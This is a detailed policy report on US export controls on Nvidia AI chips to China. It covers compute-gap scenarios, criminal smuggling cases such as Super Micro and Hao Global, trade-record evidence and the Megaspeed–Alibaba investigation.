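Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds modelled that arrangement in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026. In their transactional scenario, Trump channels Chinese demand for remote computing through large American cloud companies. In their strict scenario, the government enforces the limits on smuggling and remote access and also withdraws the H200 licences. Each result for 2030 depends on how fast China expands its own chip production.

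| Course | Compute gap in 2027 | 2030, slow Chinese expansion | 2030, fast Chinese expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x (the peak) | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

These ratios compare all the compute located in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can use, wherever it is. A chip in Virginia rented to Alibaba would therefore count on both sides, which matters most in the transactional scenario.

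Rhodium Group's figures allow a rough test of Huang's argument. Suppose he is entirely right, and strict enforcement guarantees a fast Chinese expansion while a transactional deal guarantees a slow one. The US lead in 2030 would then be 5x under either policy, and the lead in 2027 would be larger under strict enforcement. In these figures, strict enforcement never leaves the United States with a smaller lead than a deal would. The case for a deal has to rest on something else, such as revenue, rare earths, or what a larger Chinese chip industry might do after 2030.

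The value of a lead in 2027 depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think this process could take only months and give whoever is ahead a lasting advantage. Anthropic adds that the United States can reasonably slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too. Huang regards self-improvement as another step in ordinary progress, and on that view the long-term competition for customers matters more.

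Goujon and Reynolds think a muddle is more likely than either course. They expect fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House to keep the government from committing itself, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance. They also conclude that both courses require Washington to shut down smuggling and unregulated rental first. Even a deal requires this, because American cloud companies cannot sell access on Washington's terms if customers can get the same chips elsewhere without those terms. This leaves little support for the situation before November 2026, even among people who want to do business with China.

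### The facts in dispute

There is no agreed count of the smuggled chips. McGuire thought that getting one was the most important purpose of the December hearings, but Huang did not provide it. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. A low count would badly weaken the claim that determined buyers always get what they want, but a high count would be consistent with both that claim and the view that enforcement is poor. Telling the two apart would require seeing whether the flow of chips shrinks once the government spends seriously on stopping it.

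The more compute Chinese developers rented, the more the rentals undermined the controls, and the more leverage Washington would lose by cutting them off. Washington therefore faced a serious trade-off only if they rented a great deal. The effect on the compute gap, counted by user, depends on how much compute was smuggled, how much was rented, and how fast the American stock grows.

Finally, there is the least evidence about the downsides of closing the leaks. These include inspectors' salaries, Nvidia's lost sales in Asia, any response from Beijing involving its rare earths, and any extra growth at Huawei. The United States had never restricted smuggling and large-scale rental at the same time before November 2026, so most claims about these downsides are still forecasts.

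## Smuggling routes and the prosecutions that describe them

The most detailed accounts of how controlled chips reach China come from criminal cases. American prosecutors have brought at least six since the summer of 2025, and authorities in Singapore and Taiwan have brought others. Many of the prosecutors' claims are still unproven, though guilty pleas support parts of the two best-documented American cases.

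### From Nvidia to the buyer

Nvidia sells mainly to "well-known partners", a spokesperson told the magazine The Wire China. These partners mount the GPUs on baseboards, circuit boards that connect up to eight of them, and build the boards into servers. A server may then pass through a distributor, a broker who found the customer, and one or more freight companies before it reaches a data centre. Each business deals mostly with those directly before and after it in the chain, so information about the server's true destination can be lost at several points.

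At the sale, the earliest stage, a server maker asks who will use the machine but depends heavily on the customer's answer. Lenovo, which has headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina, sold Nvidia chips to a Texas shell company whose owner lied about where they were going. Lenovo told The Wire China that this was a standard domestic sale and that the customer had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Because the sale was domestic, BIS had no licence application to examine.

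The companies that move the goods may know even less. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), the sworn statement of a BIS special agent, describes a US logistics firm whose orders gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, but not their contents. Exporters or their agents must file an electronic declaration for any shipment worth $2,500 or more. In this case they allegedly declared Nvidia GPUs as "adapters" or "contactor controllers".

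A stop in a third country hides the final destination even when the declaration correctly identifies the goods. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that in a Los Angeles case, the paperwork looked valid when the shipments left the United States because exports to the stated destinations, Malaysia and Singapore, did not then require licences. Any onward shipment to China would start where US customs officers could not stop it. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States.

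Payments can reveal a Chinese buyer that the shipping papers hide. ALX Solutions, a California company, sent more than 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Southeast Asia, but companies in China and Hong Kong paid for them, The Decoder reports. The chips in the Texas case also had Chinese buyers, but their money came through intermediaries in several countries. A seller who checks only the account that sent the final payment may not learn who the buyer is.

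Erich Grunewald, whose 2023 forecast set the threshold of 25,000 smuggled chips a year, told The Wire China that Nvidia could do perfect checks and still fail if a server maker did not do its own. In the largest American case, prosecutors allege that people inside the server maker organised the deception.

### Super Micro and the dummy servers

In March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the servers' manufacturer only as a publicly traded American company. The Standard's *US charges 3 people tied to Super Micro Computer* identifies it as Super Micro Computer. Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro nor Nvidia.

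Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through its facilities in Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To get Super Micro's internal approval for each allocation, the defendants and the buyer's executives allegedly prepared false records naming the Southeast Asian company as the end user.

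Press reports tend to quote the largest figure in the case, $2.5 billion, which is roughly what the Southeast Asian company spent on Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" of these servers went on to China, but they give a value for only one period, at least about $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025. The $510 million is a minimum for those few weeks, and the $2.5 billion is the most this buyer could have passed on from Super Micro. The indictment does not establish where between them the true figure lies. It lists the H100, H200 and B200 as the controlled chips, according to Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

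The company's compliance team eventually checked on its servers and counted 2,107 of them in August 2025, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of replicas across the whole scheme. If each of the 2,107 servers was supposed to contain eight GPUs, the audit should have covered nearly 17,000 chips.

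The Commerce Department then arranged its own inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies at a rented warehouse, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December 2025, the day before the inspection, and reports that Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer. The U.S. Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not claim that it worked. Prosecutors say the company's own auditors had been fooled four months earlier.

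In the cloud-company scheme that Grunewald and Aird imagined in 2023, the smugglers kept a fifth of their chips running in case an inspector visited. Replica servers would be cheaper, since the smugglers could sell every working one. They would also be easier to expose, because an inspector who asked to see a program running would find that nothing worked, though one who checked only stickers and boxes would miss this.

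Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, Freifeld reports from the court docket. He admitted four counts, which China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice. The charges announced in March did not include obstruction. EconoTimes gives 12 November as the date of the plea agreement, which requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

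Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Super Micro began an internal investigation and in May 2026 disclosed a second subpoena from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Sun's plea makes it hard to argue that there was no conspiracy, but it does not prove that Liaw took part or establish how many servers went to China. Sun's testimony might help answer both questions, and Liaw's lawyers could challenge it at trial.

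### The Houston case

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

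The Wire China reconstructed the purchases from court documents. Hsu bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo in October 2024 for $10.8 million, which comes to about $22,500 a chip if every board held eight. He told Lenovo that the chips were for an American user, but his buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong without being stopped.

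He next ordered 300 baseboards carrying 2,400 GPUs for $55.6 million, this time naming an AI company in Thailand as the end user. According to the court documents, the buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. The Wire China found a website registration and a supplier's filings linking Fortune Global to Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics firm that specialises in data centres. BIS agents intercepted the first shipment in Atlanta in February 2025.

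Hsu then began sending chips to warehouses around New York. O'Neill alleges that Fanyue Gong, the owner of a Brooklyn technology company, hired workers who covered Nvidia's labels with labels for an apparently fictitious brand, SANDKYAN. One worker told agents he had done this four or five times, taking instructions from a group chat of 20 to 30 people. Investigators believe some of the relabelled shipments went out through Canada.

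In May 2025 agents learned of pallets of chips waiting in a New Jersey warehouse, watched people relabelling the chips and quietly removed the goods. The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken them. Someone connected to Fortune Global offered an undercover agent a $1 million ransom, on condition that a team could inspect the chips first. Prosecutors say Benlin Yuan organised the team. He ran the American subsidiary of Beijing Asiacom, a data-centre contractor whose clients include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The inspectors were satisfied, an associate wired the ransom to an account the government controlled, and agents detained the goods again when three lorries came to collect them.

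The $160 million figure is a poor estimate of the value of the chips that reached China. It covers attempted as well as completed exports, and it matches the price of the roughly 7,000 chips that Hsu originally agreed to buy. O'Neill puts Hsu's purchases from Lenovo at $60 million or more. The authorities say they seized over $50 million of GPUs in the wider operation, which also involved chips from other suppliers. The Wire China notes that two sets of pallets at the New Jersey warehouse came from a Massachusetts vendor whom prosecutors had not charged.

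Hsu faced up to ten years in prison, with sentencing originally set for 18 February 2026. Prosecutors accuse Gong of conspiring to smuggle goods and Yuan of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the statute that authorizes the chip rules. Both have pleaded not guilty.

A policy change complicated their case. The Justice Department announced the charges on 8 December 2025, the day Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Defence lawyers argued that records of the president's dealings with Nvidia and China might help show their client was innocent. In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House communications, having indicated that he would dismiss the case if they refused, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the records were privileged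 and that exporting the chips in 2025 had still required a licence, whatever the president said later.

Hoyt withdrew the demand on 15 June (Bloomberg Law, *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records*, 2026) and postponed the trial without setting a new date. The prosecutors' argument looks legally sound, since a policy announced in December cannot license a shipment made the previous spring. A jury might still wonder how dangerous the H200s were if the government was willing to allow their sale for a 25% fee.

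This dispute concerned what prosecutors had to disclose, and Hoyt's orders did not exclude any evidence. EconoTimes reports a separate ruling that excluded key evidence in one of the five American prosecutions it covers, but it does not name the case or give the judge's reason, so the ruling's effect is unclear.

### Smaller buyers, failed orders and a $300 million case

Prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, allege that four people used a company called Janford Realtor to buy GPUs for customers in China. The company never took part in a property deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Two of the defendants, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, owned and controlled Janford. Fortune reports that the indictment accuses them and a third defendant of finding buyers in China and then placing orders through Janford and another American company. The fourth defendant, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied chips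 through his electronics company in Alabama.

Prosecutors said in a November 2025 indictment that two shipments took 400 A100s to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) puts the money wired from China at $3.89 million. The 400 A100s equal only about 126 H100e, so the case matters more for its smuggling method than for its effect on the compute gap.

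Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang set up ALX Solutions shortly after the October 2022 controls. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that they knowingly exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. If the allegations are correct, they had been shipping chips for nearly three years when agents arrested them in August 2025. Prosecutors charged them under the Export Control Reform Act, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

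In March 2026 the authorities arrested Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English over server orders that were never shipped. The three allegedly planned the purchases in a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership". In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for $170 million, and 600 of them allegedly contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The stated end users were in Thailand. Gerut reports that one company's compliance controls stopped the order, and that a later attempt to buy another 500 servers also failed.

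Messages in the court file suggest that the men understood the law. When Kelly drafted a pitch to potential partners, Zheng allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." At the time of the arrests, prosecutors had until June to bring formal charges. The case shows that a seller's checks can work, at least against careless buyers. It also shows that people were trying to buy hundreds of servers just as the October 2023 rule was coming out.

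The most recent American case may be the largest after Super Micro. Federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle over $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Dennis identifies him as Greg Lui of Earthmade Computer and dates the case to 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that the servers travelled from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China, and that $176 million of the money moved by wire. The case is at an early stage, and both figures come from the prosecution.

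### Charges in Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would receive servers worth about $390 million. Because the offence is lying to the supplier, the charge does not depend on American export law, and prosecutors can win without showing that the servers ended up in China.

Later, Singapore charged another executive, a Chinese national, over the purchase of 917 servers. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* calls the servers smuggled, but the article refers to questionable purchases of machines that may contain Nvidia chips. The article's wording is safer while the case is pending. Malaysia has meanwhile begun investigating whether a subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the centre of the December Senate hearing, re-exported AI hardware it had imported.

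Taiwan's case involves people higher up the supply chain. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people, including Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager, for allegedly selling AI servers illegally to Chinese customers. The prosecutors call the manager, surnamed Zhang, the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The article describes this as the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.

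The scheme allegedly involved 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a more recent chip than any named in the American cases. Prosecutors say 74 of the servers entered China, according to EconoTimes. At eight GPUs each, that would be 592 chips. The number is small, but the case matters because a manager at Nvidia is better placed than an outside broker to know which explanations the company will accept. If the charge holds up, Nvidia would need to check its own staff as well as its partners.

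The dollar figures attached to all these cases measure different things:

| Case | Figure | What it counts | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion | Servers sold to the Southeast Asian buyer, with at least $510 million worth allegedly sent to China in a few weeks | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw pleaded not guilty, Chang at large |
| Hao Global, Houston | $160 million | Exports and attempted exports | Hsu pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, trial postponed in June 2026 |
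| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100s | Chips allegedly shipped to China | Four people indicted, November 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, California | Tens of millions of dollars | Alleged exports | Two people arrested, August 2025 |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | $170 million | One order that failed | Three people arrested, March 2026 |
| Earthmade, Los Angeles | Over $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled | Owner arrested, case dated October 2026 |
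| Singapore, 2025 | $390 million | Servers in alleged fraud on suppliers | Three people charged |
| Singapore, later case | 917 servers | Purchases that may include Nvidia chips | One executive charged, reported November 2026 |
| Taiwan | 130 B300 servers | Servers in the alleged scheme, 74 of which allegedly entered China | Nine people indicted, August 2026 |

Dennis adds up four of the American cases to get roughly $974 million in diverted chips and servers. The sum combines servers that allegedly reached China, attempted exports and, in the Tampa case, wire payments, so it is neither a minimum nor an estimate of what reached China.

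### Traces in trade and procurement records

Researchers can also look for smuggled chips without relying on prosecutions. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average. That is a little more than the price per server in the failed Thai order, roughly $227,000, so a typical shipment may have been a single server.

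C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. They obtained the chips through companies without credentials, as part of larger equipment contracts worth millions of dollars. Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. They paid about $30,000 a chip, roughly a third more than Hsu paid Lenovo for H100s, although the chips may have been different models and the price may have included other costs.

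These quantities are tiny. The alleged Super Micro diversions over a few weeks in spring 2025 were worth 38 times as much as all 50 shipments combined. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because its procurement records cover only about six months and it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly. The second limit is serious because a search for Nvidia GPUs will miss a baseboard declared as an "adapter", so the trade data over-represent smugglers who described their goods honestly.

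The records give some evidence of who ends up using the chips, which the criminal cases mostly do not show. Lennart Heim told The Wire China, in discussing the Houston case, that schemes of that size were unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 or more GPUs that frontier developers need. He thought that chips in such quantities might go to research institutions or military users, who can run simulations on smaller clusters. The university purchases are consistent with the first possibility. Nvidia disputes the second, saying that China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications. A university's ties to the defence industry do not show what it used its chips for.

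### Similar methods, and the cases nobody sees

The front companies vary, but in nearly all the American cases somebody allegedly invented an end user in a place that needed no licence, usually in Southeast Asia and sometimes in the United States. Most of the defendants were middlemen, and their schemes involved little technical sophistication. Grunewald told The Wire China that many smugglers are opportunists who already run an ordinary trading company and find that reselling GPUs pays better. Such people are easy to replace. It is harder to replace a sales executive at a server maker who can steer an allocation worth hundreds of millions of dollars past his own compliance department. Prosecutors in the Super Micro and Taiwan cases allege that smugglers had that kind of help.

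Some of the resemblance may come from how investigators find cases. American agents are most likely to notice chips that pass through American warehouses, ports and banks. In the Houston case, they received information about pallets in New Jersey. A server built in Taiwan, sold to a company in Malaysia and paid for from Hong Kong would leave far less for them to find. Heim was struck that Hsu's group operated inside the United States, where law enforcement is most active, and asked how many more schemes like it existed. The group's willingness to operate there could mean that smugglers generally felt safe, or that more careful smugglers worked elsewhere.

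The cases also don't show how often smuggling succeeds. Prosecutors know about the orders that companies refused and the pallets that agents seized, but nobody knows how many shipments arrived unnoticed. The dates of the charges don't show whether smuggling is growing, either. The March 2026 arrests concerned orders placed in 2023, and David Rybicki, a defence lawyer quoted by Gerut, says that most investigations take years. The 2026 prosecutions therefore mostly cover smuggling from 2023 to 2025, before the United States began licensing H200 sales to China.

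Officials also decide which suspicions become cases. In December 2026, unnamed insiders told CBS News that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had impeded investigations into chip smuggling. One source said that cases had "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI instead (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, 2026). Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December. If the allegations are true, the public record is missing some schemes that investigators had found, as well as those they never noticed.

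## The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, imported more Nvidia hardware than any defendant in the criminal cases allegedly handled. US officials suspect that some of it went on to China, but no charges against the company had become public by early December 2026. Megaspeed also ran chips in Southeast Asia for the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Such rentals were mostly legal at the time. The evidence for the rental is much stronger than for the smuggling.

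### From a Chinese gaming group to an Nvidia partner

Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing company. 7Road's owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Five months after the first chip rules of October 2022, 7Road split off the Singapore business and sold it to a British Virgin Islands entity controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. She had been a director of a Shanghai fund that invested in 7Road. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, sets out this chain of ownership.

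Alice Huang's entity sold Megaspeed to a newly formed Singaporean shell company three weeks after the October 2023 rule extended the licence requirement to Chinese-headquartered buyers anywhere in the world. The shell company was owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days after the sale, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres at the time. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets.

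The timing suggests that the sale was a response to the new rule, but a company that meant to comply would also have restructured then. Whether control really changed hands matters more. Corporate filings stopped listing Alice Huang as managing director after eight months, yet US agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Singapore's police investigated her as one of Megaspeed's key controllers and concluded that she had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role. A human resources manager told The New York Times that Tan was never at the Singapore office and that most directors were based in China.

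Nvidia's compliance team found that Megaspeed was "wholly owned and operated" by a company headquartered outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. Nvidia may be right about the registered shareholders, but its claim about who operated Megaspeed looks doubtful. C4ADS says only that the ultimate owners may have ties to China. If Megaspeed's real headquarters had been in China, it would have needed a licence for every controlled chip it bought.

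### Alibaba's money

By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 800 times the cash it had held two years earlier. Most of the money must have come from outside the company. McGuire writes that Alibaba committed to be Megaspeed's anchor customer, and that Megaspeed then received billions of dollars in financing.

Corporate records indicate that some of the money may have come from Alibaba. On 18 June 2024 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean company that Alibaba owns. Apex could claim the assets if Speedmatrix broke certain obligations, and the arrangement was still active in November 2026, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). A shipping record shows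 that $25.4 million worth of servers left California for Speedmatrix nine days after the pledge. The servers contained H800s, which Nvidia could no longer sell in China.

Culper Research, an investment firm that stood to profit from a fall in Nvidia's share price, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba might have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Reuters later reviewed internal Megaspeed documents that give the allegation some support (*Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). One entry records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex for 615 computing systems, and another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips.

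Both entries come to about $3.45 million per system. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72. Megaspeed's imports of GB300s, a recent Blackwell model, cost about $45,000 a chip, or $3.2 million for 72. If the "systems" are these racks, Apex was funding roughly the full price of the hardware, for about 76,000 chips in total.

On paper, Alibaba was renting, because both transactions amended an agreement to supply computing power. Large customers often pay in advance, and one that has paid billions would reasonably want security over the equipment. But the 2023 rule restricted purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and a customer that provides the money for the machines and can claim them after a default looks much like a buyer. A court or BIS might have to decide whether Alibaba was renting or buying. The documents do not identify who used the computing power or show any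 hardware reaching China.

Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips, but this denial does not settle who paid for them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* that Alibaba also dismissed as "groundless" a New York Times investigation into its work with Megaspeed and its ties to a laboratory linked to China's military.

### The Aivres route

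Aivres Systems, a server maker in San Jose, California, supplied most of the chips in the nearly $2 billion of shipments that The New York Times examined, according to Malaysian import records. According to corporate data, Aivres is the American subsidiary of Inspur, one of China's largest server makers. In 2023 the United States put Inspur on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, for trying to obtain American technology for Chinese military supercomputers.

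Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips because BIS licenses exports, and a delivery to San Jose is not an export. Legal experts told the newspaper that a California-based company that books its sales as a US company can buy freely, even if its parent is on the Entity List. Sending the finished servers to Malaysia was an export, but Malaysia was not yet a controlled destination and Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company. Neither step required a licence, so BIS had no chance to review the sales in advance.

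Inspur's subsidiary could therefore get the chips more easily in California than in Kuala Lumpur, where the 2023 rule would have required a licence. The November 2026 rules require a licence to send the servers to Malaysia, but Aivres can still buy the chips. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that Nvidia had no plans to supply Aivres and was still finishing its checks on the firm. Aivres and Inspur did not respond to Reuters.

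### How many chips are missing

The published figures on Megaspeed come from different records and cannot simply be added together.

| Figure | What it counts | Original source |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | Restricted Nvidia hardware shipped to Speedmatrix, June 2024 to June 2025 | The New York Times |
| 136,000 chips, $4.6 billion | Minimum imports into Malaysia and Indonesia up to November 2025 | Bloomberg |
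| 17,544 GB300s, $787 million | Minimum imports into Malaysia in November 2025 | Bloomberg |
| 50,000 chips | Shortfall in Nvidia's count of sales through its partners | Bloomberg |
| $13.3 billion | 110 internal contract approvals, 2024 and 2025 | Reuters |

The $13.3 billion figure is the least useful for counting chips. It covers equipment orders, customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans, so the same rack could be counted twice, once when Apex put down a deposit and again when Megaspeed ordered it. Some approved contracts may also never have led to deliveries.

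The 50,000 comes from a count that Nvidia gave US officials of chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. Bloomberg found the count 50,000 too low, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. If Bloomberg was comparing it with the 136,000 imports, Nvidia had counted about 86,000:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

This subtraction compares customs records with sales records, so it does not show that 50,000 chips have physically disappeared. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting also insinuates that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. The gap in the records and the shortfall in the data centres may well involve the same chips, but the published accounts do not establish this. If 50,000 chips did go to China, they would add between 50,000 H100e (if all were H100s) and about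 125,000 H100e (if all were B200s), enough to matter in any estimate of total smuggling.

There are several innocent explanations. Nvidia's records may have been incomplete, since its partners sell the servers and may not report every buyer. Some of the chips could be in Megaspeed's facilities outside Malaysia, because the company has subsidiaries in five overseas markets. Others could be in storage until a data centre has the space and power for them. Megaspeed made most of its Nvidia purchases in a six-week period that ended in May, according to the news aggregator Crypto News Navigator. If that was in 2025, it may have been stocking up before the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, which would have left it with more chips than it could install.

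Nvidia has relied on the storage explanation. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. The next month it said it had checked more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found there. Nvidia had also given Washington a list of eight data-centre operators it said it had visited. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, which Nvidia declined to discuss with Bloomberg.

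Some of the evidence for diversion has other possible explanations. When a BIS official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian site in September 2024, Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes. This made officials suspicious, because smugglers sometimes show inspectors boxed hardware before shipping it elsewhere. But Megaspeed had only been receiving large shipments for about three months, and some of the servers could have been waiting for installation. Crypto News Navigator also reports that a Chinese company with Megaspeed's branding advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai for work on restricted Nvidia GPUs. The advertisements are some evidence of diversion, but engineers in Shanghai could do much of that work remotely on chips in Malaysia.

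Nvidia's statements about Megaspeed are hard to reconcile. In October 2025 it told The New York Times that Megaspeed ran "a small commercial cloud", although Megaspeed had become the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. It confirmed that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months but gave no reason. US officials later revealed that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg it had asked the US government whether it needed to stop selling to Megaspeed and was told it did not. Around August 2026 its general counsel, Tim Teter, reportedly told a White House official that Nvidia had stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity around Alice Huang.

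Even if all these statements are true, the "no sell" list did not stop the supply. Megaspeed imported the 17,544 GB300s five months after Nvidia's ban. Nvidia says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components, but $787 million worth of chips is far too much for repairs. McGuire suspects that Aivres may have supplied chips after the ban. The Reuters documents include an $804 million order for GB300s from a supplier linked to Inspur (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*). The amounts are close, so the order and the imports may be the same transaction, but this is an inference.

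### Investigations and the December 2026 hearings

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month agents inspected a site with Singaporean law enforcement and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published this timeline in a joint statement in mid-November 2026.

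Singapore had been investigating since February 2025 whether Megaspeed and several other companies made false declarations when they bought servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. In February 2026 the police concluded they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence. They gave her a warning over her inaccurate statements, and Singapore barred her from returning. Singapore's prime minister said in November that the investigations into Megaspeed itself were continuing.

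Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said on 23 December 2025 that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had confirmed there was no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has also said that investigators "debunked" the diversion claims in 2025. The joint statement describes a criminal investigation that was still open in November 2026, so the US government evidently did not consider the matter closed.

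On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List. The rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). BIS did not have to prove diversion to list them, and it did not claim in the rule that any took place. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and BIS will refuse applications by default.

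Congress took up the case after reports that Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), and that US intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. China calls the espionage claims groundless, and Singapore did not investigate her for spying. The relationship matters to the chip inquiry mainly because, if Nvidia did overlook warning signs, it might explain why the company trusted Megaspeed. Bloomberg also reported that Teter called Kessler, the head of BIS, in late summer 2025 to ask whether the bureau had a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang.

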